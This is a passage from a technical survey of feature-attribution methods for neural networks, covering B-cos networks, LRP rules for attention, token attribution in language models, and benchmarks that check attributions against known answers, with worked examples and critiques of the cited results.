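where ŵ is the weight vector scaled to length 1 and cos(x, ŵ) is the cosine of the angle between the input and the weights. With B = 1, this is an ordinary weighted sum. A larger B reduces the output when the two point in different directions. For x = (3, 4) and B = 2, weights of (0.6, 0.8) match the input's direction and give 5, while weights of (1, 0) give 3 · 0.6 = 1.8. Training rewards large outputs for the correct class, so it pushes the weights to resemble the patterns that they detect.

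If we hold the cosines at their values for one image, every layer is linear, and the whole network reduces to a single set of weights W(x). The contribution of input i is W_i(x) · x_i. The network has no biases, so the contributions add up exactly to the class score. Each pixel has six input values (red, green, blue, and 1 minus each of these), so black pixels can contribute too.

*B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Singh and colleagues, 2023) extended the design to many architectures, and its best models exceeded 80% accuracy on ImageNet. In vision transformers, completeness fails because the network adds position information that doesn't come from the image. Raising B from 1.25 to 2.5 lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, from 93.8% to 92.4%, but the contributions became better at locating the relevant object. *COMIX* (2025)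 uses B-cos networks to build explanations from prototypes.

Böhle and colleagues say that W(x) "faithfully summarises" the network's computation. This is true of the arithmetic for one image, but W(x) changes with the image. In the example with weights (1, 0), the contributions are 1.8 for x1 and 0 for x2. Yet setting x2 to zero would raise the output from 1.8 to 3, because the remaining input would point in the same direction as the weights. With zero as the replacement value, the Shapley values are 2.4 for x1 and −0.6 for x2. The contributions depend on the choice to hold the cosines fixed, which is the same kind of choice as the treatment of gates in LRP-all, so even a network designed for attribution doesn't determine a unique answer.

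### Convolutional networks, vision transformers and Mamba

Many current image models are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and connect them by attention, or state-space models such as Vision Mamba. Stefani and colleagues compared heatmaps for these two families and for convolutional networks on chest X-rays and photographs of birds and faces, judging the maps against records of where people looked. The convolutional networks produced more diffuse maps, while the vision transformers' maps concentrated on small details. Vision Mamba's maps matched human gaze well on the medical images but less well on natural ones.

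These differences may come from the attribution methods rather than the networks. Stefani and colleagues used Grad-CAM and two related methods for the convolutional networks, and versions of LRP for the other two families. The Grad-CAM methods enlarge a coarse map, which makes it diffuse whatever the network does, while LRP can assign relevance to much smaller regions. Running the same method, such as occlusion with identical patches, on all three families would help separate the effect of the network from that of the method.

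Grain isn't limited to convolutional networks. Muzellec and colleagues report that their findings held for a vision transformer, which has no max-pooling. One likely source of the grain is the first step, which cuts the image into patches and is equivalent to a convolution with a large stride. *DAVE* (2026) reduces grain in vision transformers in the same way as SmoothGrad, except that it averages input-dependent weights, similar to W(x) in a B-cos network, instead of raw gradients.

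## Attribution in transformers and language models

A transformer updates one vector per token, layer by layer. At position j, an attention head compares the query q_j with the key k_i of each visible position i and uses the resulting weights to average the values v_i:

Z_ji = q_j · k_i / √d

A_ji = exp(Z_ji) / Σ exp(Z_jm), with the sum over all visible positions m

O_j = Σ A_ji v_i

Here d is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The network adds the head's output to the vector already at position j, and a feed-forward layer then transforms each position separately.

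Both the attention weight A_ji and the value v_i depend on the input, so a word can affect the output through its value or by changing the attention weights. LSTM gates raised the same problem, but the softmax also makes the weights depend on each other. They add up to 1, so when one word gets more attention, all the others get less.

Language models add a further difficulty because they predict a token, append it to the text and run again, whereas a classifier makes one prediction for a text. An answer of 200 tokens therefore has 200 scores to attribute, and most of them depend partly on tokens the model has already generated.

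### Attention weights are not contributions

The weights A_ji are convenient but limited as attributions. They need no extra computation, are never negative and add up to 1, but each weight only determines how much a value vector is scaled. If a head gives a weight of 0.9 to a token with a value of 0 and 0.1 to a token with a value of 10, the output is 1, and all of it comes from the second token. The weights are also the same whichever class one wants to explain, and they can't show evidence against that class.

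In later layers, the head averages vectors that earlier layers have already mixed. Attention rollout, which Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema proposed in 2020, deals with this by multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers:

Ã(l) = A(l) · Ã(l−1)

Suppose there are two tokens and the first attends only to itself. In layer 1, the second position gives each token a weight of ½. In layer 2, it gives 0.2 to the first position and 0.8 to itself. For the second position's output, rollout assigns 0.2 · 1 + 0.8 · ½ = 0.6 to the first token and 0.8 · ½ = 0.4 to the second. Some versions also average each attention matrix with the identity matrix to represent the vector that bypasses the attention layer.

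Rollout follows the mixing correctly but ignores the values, the feed-forward layers and the target score. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) measured how well several methods pick out the tokens that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct needs to predict the correct next token. Each method's score is the result with only its top-ranked tokens kept, minus the result with only those tokens removed. On factual sentences, rollout scored 2.5, below the 8.6 of a random ranking. It did better than random on questions about a passage (28.9 against 1.8) and on film reviews (7.1 against 1.5).

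Averaging the attention weights from the last token scored 72.4 on the passage questions, ahead of Integrated Gradients at 61.6. Attention weights can rank tokens well on some tasks, perhaps because the answer can be copied from the passage, but they don't give the size or sign of a token's contribution.

### Two rules for passing relevance through attention

CP-LRP, which Ameen Ali and colleagues introduced in 2022, treats the attention weights as constants. The average is then an ordinary weighted sum, and each value receives the share A_ji v_i / O_j of the relevance. This is the same choice as LRP-all for LSTM gates. AttnLRP, by Reduan Achtibat and colleagues (2024), gives half of each share to the value and half to the weight, as LRP-half does. It then passes the weights' half back through the softmax with a first-order Taylor expansion:

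R(Z_ji) = Z_ji · [ R(A_ji) − A_ji · Σ R(A_jm) ]

Finally, it splits R(Z_ji) equally between the query and the key.

For example, a position might attend to two tokens, with comparisons Z of 1.10 and 0. The softmax turns these into weights of ¾ and ¼. If the values are 2 and 6, the output is 1.5 + 1.5 = 3, and we give it a relevance of 3.

| | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| First value | 1.5 | 0.75 |
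| Second value | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| First comparison | 0 | −0.41 |
| Second comparison | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 1.09 |

The negative sign under AttnLRP makes sense because raising the first comparison moves weight from the value of 6 to the value of 2, which lowers the output. The size is exactly half of what gradient × input would give. But the weights received 1.5 units of relevance, their half of the total, and passed on −0.41. The missing relevance belongs to the constant term of the Taylor expansion, since a softmax produces equal weights even when every comparison is zero. Jantsch and colleagues use the same expansion and accept that it breaks completeness.

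The relevances from the expansion can also change when the network's output does not. If both comparisons rise by 1, the weights and the output stay the same, but the relevances of the comparisons change from −0.41 and 0 to −0.79 and 0.38.

CP-LRP avoids these problems by ignoring one of the two ways a word can matter, its effect on where heads attend. If a question begins with "where", that word may direct a head to "Warsaw" instead of "1867" in the passage, but CP-LRP gives it no credit for this. Achtibat and colleagues consider this unfaithful. Jantsch and colleagues divide the credit among the query, key and value paths, using adjustable weights that add up to 1. Putting all the weight on the value path treats attention as CP-LRP does. Their method needs one forward and one backward pass and had the highest total on all three of their datasets, but their comparison of input attributions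 didn't include CP-LRP or AttnLRP.

### One product, two groupings

Splitting products in half also makes the attributions depend on the order in which the network multiplies its inputs. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with f = x1·x2·x3 at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. If the network computes (x1·x2)·x3, the rule gives 12 to x3 and 6 each to x1 and x2. If it computes x1·(x2·x3), the rule gives 12 to x1 and 6 each to x2 and x3. The table adds other methods, with a reference input of zeros.

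| Method | x1 | x2 | x3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, (x1·x2)·x3 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Equal split, x1·(x2·x3) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Gradient × input | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Integrated Gradients | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Shapley value | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |

AttnLRP's rule therefore violates implementation invariance. The same regrouping is possible in linear attention, a variant without the softmax, because (QKᵀ)V and Q(KᵀV) are the same matrix. You et al. built both versions with shared weights and trained them to recognise 14-by-14-pixel images of handwritten digits, reaching 85% accuracy. AttnLRP's attributions for the two versions had a correlation of only 0.79 with each other, and correlations of 0.07 and −0.07 with leave-one-out.

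Integrated Gradients gave identical attributions for both versions, but its correlation with leave-one-out was −0.37. The negative sign may be an artifact, because the researchers scaled every list of attributions to add up to 1, which would reverse all the signs in a list with a negative total.

In an ordinary transformer, a softmax between the two multiplications prevents this regrouping. The experiment shows that the rule depends on the grouping, but not how much this matters in models such as BERT. You and colleagues suggest treating a whole attention block as one unit, but they don't yet have a rule for doing so.

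### Agreement with leave-one-out in BERT

You and colleagues studied the softmax in two versions of the 12-layer BERT-base, trained to classify the film reviews in SST and IMDB. They computed leave-one-out scores by masking tokens and correlated these scores with each method's attributions. They also removed tokens in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least, and compared the scores that remained.

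| Method | SST: correlation | SST: removal test | IMDB: correlation | IMDB: removal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

CP-LRP agreed much better with leave-one-out on SST, but on IMDB the difference was only 0.01. In the removal tests, CP-LRP lagged behind AttnLRP by 0.04 on SST but did better on IMDB, so the claim in the paper's summary that CP-LRP lags in these tests is true only for SST.

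You and colleagues then used CP-LRP in some layers and AttnLRP in the rest. On SST, using CP-LRP only in layers 7 to 12 gave a correlation of 0.55, slightly higher than using it everywhere. Using it only in layers 1 to 6 gave 0.29. They conclude that the softmax rule harms the attributions most in the middle and later layers. The IMDB results don't support this well. Using CP-LRP only in the last three layers lowered the correlation on IMDB from 0.25 to 0.21, and the best combination, with CP-LRP in the early and middle layers, reached just 0.30.

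They offer two explanations for the damage. The first is that equal attention weights can be a default that reflects no evidence, yet AttnLRP passes relevance through them. The second is that a Taylor expansion describes only small changes, while removing a token can change the weights greatly. Both are plausible, but switching from AttnLRP to CP-LRP also removes the equal split between weights and values, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the softmax.

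The weakest part of the study's argument is its treatment of leave-one-out scores as "ground-truth feature importance". In the three-factor example, the scores add up to 72 for an output of 24, because each input gets full credit for a product that needs all of them. This excess doesn't affect the correlation, since the Shapley values of 8 each are in the same proportion. But leave-one-out can also give inputs too little credit, and that does affect the correlation. In the two-input network f(x1, x2) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), it gives both inputs 0, so a method that correctly reports their joint effect would look wrong. Long reviews usually repeat their verdict, so this failure may be common on IMDB.

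The removal tests are another reason to treat agreement with leave-one-out as weak evidence of faithfulness in general. Leave-one-out itself scored below both LRP rules on both datasets, and less than half as high on IMDB. The effect of removing many tokens in turn depends on how they substitute for each other, which single removals can't measure. This matters more on IMDB, where the researchers removed blocks of 16 tokens. Agreement with leave-one-out is still a sensible goal for somebody who wants the effect of single removals without running the network once for every token.

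### Relevance for positions

Attention by itself does not account for word order, so transformers need separate position information. BERT adds a learned vector for each position to the token's vector. Most recent language models instead use rotary encoding, which rotates the queries and keys in every layer by angles that depend on their position. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting LRP* that earlier versions of LRP for transformers assigned no relevance to either kind of position information.

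Their method, PA-LRP, treats each input as a token together with its position. For added vectors, it applies the ε-rule to each entry of the sum:

R(P_i) = P_i / (P_i + E_i + ε) · R(P_i + E_i)

If the position contributes 1 to an entry and the token contributes 3, and the entry has a relevance of 8, the position receives about 2 and the token about 6. For rotary encoding, PA-LRP multiplies the relevance of each rotated query and key by ½ and assigns the sum to the rotation. It does this separately in every layer, then adds up the positive parts of all position and token relevances. The rules conserve relevance, but this last step discards the evidence against a prediction, so the final scores no longer add up to the target score.

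On IMDB reviews with LLaMA-2 7B, an error measure based on restoring tokens was 6.52 for PA-LRP, 6.79 for position relevance alone, and 7.63 for AttnLRP. On multiple-choice questions with LLaMA-3 8B, position relevance alone did slightly better than full PA-LRP (61.0 against 61.3, with 66.4 for AttnLRP). On image transformers, PA-LRP did better in all six comparisons where the least relevant patches were removed first, but in only three of the six where the most relevant were removed first.

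Bakish and colleagues take these results to mean that positions carry a distinct and important signal. With rotary encoding, though, a position's relevance comes directly from the relevance of that token's query and key. A high position score may therefore mean only that the token mattered to the attention, regardless of its position. Moving the token and rerunning the network would help show whether its position mattered too.

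### Combining scores over an answer

A user usually wants to explain a whole answer. Language models supply a natural target score for this, since the log-probability of an answer y to a prompt x is a sum over its tokens:

log p(y | x) = Σ log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

If an attribution method satisfies linearity, the attributions for an answer are the sum of the attributions for its tokens. Summing logits is harder to justify, because adding a constant to every logit at one step would change the total but none of the probabilities. Summing attributions can also hide effects, such as when an input word makes one part of the answer more likely and another part less likely.

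When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the final answer may depend mostly on the last few lines of reasoning, which in turn depend on the prompt. Attributing the answer only to the tokens that influence it directly would assign nearly all of the attribution to the reasoning. Suppose a prompt token influences a reasoning token with strength 0.8, the reasoning token influences the answer with strength 0.5, and the prompt token's direct influence on the answer is 0.1. The indirect route adds 0.8 · 0.5 = 0.4, which is four fifths of the prompt token's total influence on the answer.

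FlashTrace, by Wenbo Pan and colleagues (2026), follows such routes back through the generated text for a limited number of steps. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, include routes of every length in VTRACE, their method for models that read images and text. If W contains the direct influence of each token on each later one, all the routes together are

R = γW + γ²W² + γ³W³ + … = (I − γW)⁻¹ − I

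where I is the identity matrix and γ sets the weight of longer routes. The sum is finite because tokens influence only later tokens. To fill in W, Yuan and colleagues multiply each attention weight by how well the source token's value vector lines up with the change at the receiving position, and keep only the positive results.

In one photograph, the crucial evidence was an officer's cap. It ranked 164th of 176 image patches by direct influence, 51st by the strongest single route, and 2nd by all routes together. To make image and text scores comparable, VTRACE removes the whole image, the whole text, and then both, and computes Shapley values with the image and the text as the two players. If these removals lower the log-probability by 6, 8 and 10, the image gets ½ · (6 + 10 − 8) = 4 and the text gets 6. VTRACE then rescales the image scores so that the image and text totals have the ratio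 4:6.

The table shows results for the model Qwen3-VL-8B, averaged over five sets of visual questions (MMStar, MathVista, MMMU, MMMU-Pro and MathVerse). Restoring the top-ranked tokens should bring back the response quickly, and removing them should destroy it quickly.

| Method | Restoring tokens (higher is better) | Removing tokens (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| VTRACE | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| FlashTrace | 0.58 | 0.22 |
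| AttnLRP | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| Attention rollout | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| HETA | 0.52 | 0.26 |

Leaving out the indirect routes hurt VTRACE far more than leaving out the rescaling. For about 3,000 tokens, VTRACE used 31 GB of memory, compared with 87 GB for AttnLRP. It took 0.26 seconds to explain every generated token and 0.24 seconds to explain a single span. However, the tests change the prompt while keeping the written reasoning fixed. They measure how probable the model's original response remains, but without the evidence the model might have written a different one.

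### Curvature and probability

HETA, the lowest-ranked method in the table for restoring tokens, comes from Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*. It was designed for text and explains one generated token at a time:

a_i = M_i · (½ S_i + ½ K_i)

M_i is a version of attention rollout that accounts for the size of the value vectors. S_i measures curvature, meaning how fast the slopes change when token i's vector changes. K_i measures how much masking token i changes the predicted probabilities. Because M_i multiplies the rest of the score, a token with a low M_i gets a low score even if masking it changes the prediction completely.

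For some functions, such as x² at zero, curvature can reveal an input's influence where the gradient is zero, but it doesn't solve saturation. In the two-input network at (1, 1), the score is flat in every direction, so the slope and the curvature are both 0. In the example Pramanik and colleagues give to support using curvature, log(1 + exp(z)) for very negative z, the curvature is almost exactly as small as the slope.

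The HETA paper still reports large gains. On a test of long-range word associations with the model GPT-J, HETA scored 10.3 on a soft deletion metric, and the next best method scored 2.1. A second test placed an irrelevant story before the passage containing the answer and subtracted the story's share of the attribution from the passage's share. HETA's reported score of 4.8 can't follow from this definition, because its attribution scores are never negative and the shares add up to 1, so the difference can't exceed 1. The labels for the relevant words also came from two GPT models rather than from people.

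HETA also requires a lot of computation, because it needs a masked run for every token as well as the curvature calculations. Pramanik and colleagues acknowledge the extra time and memory. For a model with 70 billion parameters, they computed curvature only in the last six layers.

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, use nothing but the model's output probabilities. Their score for prompt token i is

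a_i = log [ p(response | prompt) / p(response | prompt with token i unknown) ]

The denominator averages over every token in the vocabulary that could stand at position i, weighted by the probability the model assigns it given the rest of the prompt. This is the conditional version of removal, and it avoids grey squares and blank tokens. Suppose the actual token and one alternative each have a probability of 0.5, and the response has a probability of 0.4 with the actual token and 0.1 with the alternative. The average is 0.25, so the score is log(0.4/0.25) = 0.47. A negative score means other tokens would have made the response more likely on average.

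One such score helped explain a clumsy response from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to a prompt that began with "Passage". The model's tokenizer splits this word into "Pass" and "age", and "age" had a negative score because the model preferred "entence" there. Replacing "age" with "entence" produced the nonsense word "Passentence" but a coherent answer, which confirmed that the token affected the response.

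The method gives a score near zero to a word that the rest of the prompt makes almost certain, even if the model relies on that word. Computing the exact average also requires scoring the response after substituting every possible token at each prompt position. With GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a 30-token prompt needs about 1.5 million evaluations. Shilpika and colleagues applied the method to eight models with at most 1.7 billion parameters and seven short prompts, too few to judge how it compares with other methods.

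VTRACE and HETA assign only positive or zero scores, so neither method can show which words counted against an answer. *DeltaTrace* (2026) produces signed attributions for reasoning models, with rules for attention and for Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent alternative to attention.

### Genes instead of words

Biologists also use transformers to analyze gene activity in single cells. Cell2Sentence lists the names of a cell's most active genes in order and gives this "sentence" to a language model, while scGPT combines each gene's name with its activity. Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) compared attribution methods on such models in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*. They masked genes from most to least relevant and in the reverse order, and measured the gap between the resulting scores for the predicted cell type.

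| Method | Cell2Sentence, Pythia-410M | Cell2Sentence, Gemma2-2B | scGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, attention weights fixed | 1.20 | 1.09 | 4.95 |
| LRP, AttnLRP rule | 1.28 | 0.95 | 5.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.16 | 0.07 | −1.58 |
| Gradient × input | −0.60 | −0.12 | 0.27 |
| Attention rollout | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.89 |
| Random order | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

LRP ranked highest in all three models, but neither treatment of attention was best in all of them. Integrated Gradients came close to LRP on the smallest language model and failed on the other two. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used this same test to choose the better LRP rules for each model, which gives LRP some advantage.

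They then compared the LRP scores with marker genes, which biologists use to recognise cell types. The scores ranked these genes higher than gene activity alone did. In the Cell2Sentence models, relevance was also concentrated at the start of the list. The models could be biased towards early positions, or the most active genes could be the most informative. Because the genes are sorted by activity, this pattern alone is not enough to tell which.

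Finally, they simulated 128 genes with a known network of influences and trained a model to predict what happens when one gene is disturbed. In one test, they assumed that a biologist knows only the network's connections to the six genes that change most. LRP found these connections more often than expected by chance, but it did not match the true network significantly better than randomly rewired networks in which every gene kept its number of connections. It had identified genes that respond strongly to the disturbance, but had not distinguished those the disturbed gene regulates directly from those it affects through other genes.

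## Checking attributions against a known answer

The biologists who simulated 128 genes could tell that LRP had failed to distinguish direct from indirect regulation only because they had built the gene network themselves. Other tests also use a task in which researchers know beforehand which inputs matter. They run an attribution method on the network and compare the inputs it identifies with the ones that matter.

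A few answer keys consist of numbers, but most are masks, which only mark each input as relevant or irrelevant. Suppose the two-input network f(x1, x2) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) is given a third input that has no effect. A mask marks x1 and x2 as relevant and x3 as irrelevant. At (1, 1), leave-one-out and gradient × input assign zero to both relevant inputs, while Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value assign them nonzero values. A numerical key would also have to include the size of each input's contribution, which depends on how one defines a contribution. A mask doesn't require that definition, but it can't be used to check whether an attribution has the right size or sign.

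### A clue planted in the data

To test their rules for contextual decomposition, Godin and colleagues trained a convolutional network to distinguish singular from plural Spanish words and put an artificial character in front of some words as a clue. At a setting of 0.8, for example, 80% of singular words and 20% of plural words received it. They lowered the setting from 1 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1 and repeated the experiment five times. After training, they put the character in front of every singular test word and counted how often the rules gave it the highest contribution of any character in the word.

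When the character was fully reliable (a setting of 1), it always received the highest contribution, and the network classified all of these words correctly. As the character became less reliable, the word's real ending received the highest contribution more often. At 0.5, the character was uninformative about the label, and according to the attributions, the network's predictions no longer depended on it.

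This is the right pattern if the network relied on the character only as far as the character was reliable. But a network may not learn the planted rule. Even at a setting of 1, the plural ending -s was still there, and the network could have used both clues. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) made images in which objects in the centre and at the edge both determined the label. The trained network reached 100% accuracy, but further tests showed that it used only the objects at the edge. A faithful method would give the central objects no credit and would be marked wrong against the answer key. Many models can be equally accurate on the same data while using different information, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect.

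One remedy is to check what the network has learned before testing the attributions. Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol by Bastings and colleagues that does this for text classifiers. The experimenter inserts words that reveal the label, verifies that the trained model uses them, and then tests whether the attribution method ranks them near the top. The second step shows that the model uses the inserted words, but the model may also use other information.

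### Weights set by hand

Zhang and colleagues prefer to avoid training altogether. They set the weights of a convolutional network by hand so that it counts coloured pixels. Each image contains patches of several colours on a uniform background, and the correct class is the colour with the most pixels. The network detects a colour with ReLUs alone. For a whole number x,

above_i(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

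is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. It follows that

equals_N(x) = ReLU(above_{N−1}(x) − above_N(x))

is 1 only if x = N. A pixel has the colour (R, G, B) if all three of its values match:

match(r, g, b) = ReLU(equals_R(r) + equals_G(g) + equals_B(b) − 2)

Later layers add up the matches, so the score of a class is the number of pixels in its colour, and each of those pixels contributes equally. After the softmax, pixels in the other colours lower the class's probability, so the answer key also has negative entries.

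Zhang and colleagues counted a method as passing if its F1 score was at least 0.5. This score combines precision, the share of the attribution that falls on relevant pixels, with recall, the extent to which the attribution covers those pixels. Integrated Gradients and occlusion passed when the reference input had the images' true background colour, (20, 20, 20), and failed when it was black, (0, 0, 0). The two colours are hard to tell apart by eye, but the designers had built in unpredictable responses to unfamiliar colours, such as black, to imitate how trained networks react to out-of-distribution inputs.

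LIME passed or failed depending on which program divided the image into regions. DeepSHAP, which combines DeepLIFT with ideas from SHAP, found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. Grad-CAM passed for positive contributions when compared with a known answer that was blurred to allow for its coarse maps.

If a method fails on one such network, it cannot be faithful on all convolutional networks. Passing shows much less, because the method may still fail on another network. A failure here also may not carry over to trained networks, since few of them would respond to one exact colour and ignore the shade next to it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't fully resemble a trained network.

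*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that pairs each hand-built network with data that exercise one kind of behaviour, much as a software unit test checks one function of a program. The table shows the mean squared error against the key for four of these pairs (lower is better).

| Method | One input cancels another | A category sets another input's weight | An input of zero matters | Logical OR |
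|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.175 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.175 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient × input | 0.175 | 0 | 11.9 | 3.29 |
| Shapley values, sampled orders | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0 | 0.010 |
| LIME, no penalty | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0 | 0.064 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0 | 0.352 |

In the first column, the gradient-based methods failed because the cancellation sets hidden neurons to zero, where their slopes are also zero. They did better on networks trained on the same task (0.06 for Integrated Gradients), perhaps because training spreads the cancellation over many neurons.

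KernelSHAP's errors are more surprising, because with enough runs the coefficients of its additive formula are exactly the Shapley values, which the method in the fourth row also estimates. The gap between the two rows therefore probably comes from running KernelSHAP on too few sets of inputs. Lee and colleagues instead attribute the errors to the additive formula, which can't match a nonlinear network.

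The second column may not show errors. Suppose an input of 2 has a weight of 1 in category 0 and a weight of 3 in category 1, so the score in category 1 is 6. Relative to zeros, the Shapley values are 4 for the input and 2 for the category. The category gets some of the credit because it raises the score from 2 to 6 when the input is already present. If the key assigns all 6 to the input, as LRP-all would if the category were a gate, the Shapley values will count as wrong. Even when every weight in the network is known, comparing attributions with a numerical key partly measures whether they follow the key author's definition of attribution.

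An answer key built from experiments on the input has the same problem. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues define a component's importance as the marginal effect on the prediction of intervening on it. For single inputs, this is close to the definition of occlusion, so the key would also miss inputs that can substitute for each other.

Unit tests are most convincing when they expose a clear mistake. One of the networks in *XAI-Units* has inputs that add the same amount to every class's score, so they can't affect the probabilities. DeepLIFT should give these inputs attributions of zero, but the version in the software library Captum had an average error of 62.9 because it applied a normalising step in the wrong place. Moving the step to where DeepLIFT's inventors had recommended reduced the error to zero.

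The benchmark also includes a language model. Nobody can set its weights by hand, so Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to give one fixed response whenever a trigger word appears in the prompt. In the version that obeyed the trigger most reliably, leave-one-out assigned the trigger word its full share of 1.00. Sampled Shapley values assigned it 0.67, LIME 0.37, KernelSHAP 0.14 and Integrated Gradients 0.04. The methods ranked in the same order in the less reliable version, but even leave-one-out assigned the trigger only 0.08 there.

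Leave-one-out is best suited to a single trigger word that is enough by itself, and it would probably fail if the prompt contained that word twice. The path is a likely problem for Integrated Gradients, because the points between a blank token and a real word don't correspond to any token.

Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues (2027) extended hand-designed classifiers to vision transformers in their benchmark, *BEAM*. They found four kinds of failure in widely used methods. Accuracy differed between positive and negative pixels. Some methods highlighted every instance of a concept when only some contributed. Others explained nonlinear relationships incorrectly, or could not show that an image belonged to a class because something was absent. This last failure matters for medical scans, where a healthy result depends on finding no sign of disease.

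### Adding and subtracting two numbers

Arithmetic offers a way to keep training and still know the answer. If a network adds two numbers correctly for every pair, its output must depend on both. Arras and colleagues trained LSTMs with a single memory unit on sequences such as

(0, 0.7), (0.9, 0), (0, 0.6), (0.5, 0), (0, 0.8)

Two randomly chosen positions, the relevant ones, have their number in the first place, and all the others have it in the second. If the relevant numbers are 0.9 and 0.5, the network should output 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 for the addition task and 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 for the subtraction task. The correct attribution is 0.9 for the first relevant position, 0.5 (addition) or −0.5 (subtraction) for the second, and 0 elsewhere.

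They trained 50 networks for each task on sequences of 4 to 10 positions. On new sequences of 13 or 14 positions, the mean squared error was below 0.0001. In the subtraction task, the numbers lie between 0.5 and 1, so a network that ignored one of them would have an error of at least 0.02. The low error rules out the objection that the networks may not have learned the intended clue.

The table gives the average correlation, in per cent, between each method's attributions and the two numbers. The last column is the share of all attribution that went to the two relevant positions.

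| Method | Addition: first number | Addition: second | Subtraction: first | Subtraction: second | Subtraction: share on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 100 | 100 | 100 | −100 | 100 |
| LRP-all | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.5 | −99.3 | 99.3 |
| Gradient × input | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.9 | −98.8 | 98.3 |
| Occlusion | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 | −69.0 | 25.4 |
| Contextual decomposition | 100.0 | 100.0 | −25.9 | −50.0 | 49.4 |
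| LRP-half | 29.0 | 51.5 | 7.7 | −28.9 | 42.3 |
| LRP-abs | 7.0 | 12.4 | 1.2 | −23.0 | 15.1 |
| LRP-prop | 0.8 | 10.1 | 3.1 | −8.4 | 15.0 |

This is strong evidence for LRP-all over the other three ways of dividing relevance between a gate and a signal. In the subtraction task, LRP-abs and LRP-prop gave the relevant positions about 15% of the attribution, the same share that an even split across all positions would give them.

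Occlusion and contextual decomposition passed on addition but failed on subtraction. A network only has to accumulate numbers in its memory to add them, but it needs its gates to subtract, because it must treat a number differently if another has come before.

Arras and colleagues think that occlusion failed because the networks were trained only on inputs with two relevant numbers and gave odd outputs when one was missing. For example, suppose that a network always returned the same value when the second number was missing. Occlusion would then score the second number as n_a − n_b minus that value. This score would have a correlation of −71% with n_b, because it varies as much with the first number as with the second. Occluding an irrelevant position also creates an input unlike any in the training data, because every position there contains one number of at least 0.5 and occlusion replaces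 it with (0, 0). This may be why three quarters of the attribution went to positions that should have received none.

Arras and colleagues blame contextual decomposition's failure on saturated gates. If two terms of 5 enter a sigmoid, the averaging formula credits each with 0.25. Raising one of them to 10 leaves its credit at 0.25 because the gate was already almost fully open, so the contributions no longer reflect the size of the numbers. The treatment of products may add to the failure. The effect of the second number depends on a gate that the first helped set, and the original rules assign such joint effects to neither number.

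The test favours gradient × input because, once the positions are fixed, the correct output is a linear function of the two numbers, and gradient × input is exact for linear functions. Arras and colleagues therefore describe the task as a necessary but not sufficient test.

### Mixed documents and pasted pictures

The correct answer is less certain when the test data are more realistic. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, shuffled sentences from different newsgroup posts and joined them in groups of ten to make hybrid documents. If a network assigns a hybrid document to "electronics", the word with the highest attribution should come from an electronics post. The table shows how often it did.

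| Method | LSTM | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| LIMSSE | 83% | 89% |
| LRP | 79% | 89% |
| DeepLIFT | 78% | 89% |
| Integrated Gradients | 60% | 89% |
| Occlusion, one word at a time | 60% | 82% |
| Gradient × input | 59% | 89% |
| Random word | 22% | 21% |

Poerner and colleagues devised LIMSSE, a variant of LIME for text that runs the network on stretches of one to six words and fits an additive formula to the results. For LRP and DeepLIFT they treated gates as fixed weights, as LRP-all does. Gradient × input matched LRP on the convolutional network, as the theory for ReLU networks predicts. On the LSTM it scored 20 points lower than LRP, although it had passed the arithmetic test. Occluding seven words at a time raised occlusion's result on the LSTM from 60% to 74%, probably because several words usually indicate the topic.

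Poerner and colleagues concede that a sentence doesn't always match its document's label. For example, a positive review may contain a complaint. They ran the same test on positive and negative Yelp reviews, where picking a word at random already succeeded about 70% of the time, so high scores there mean less.

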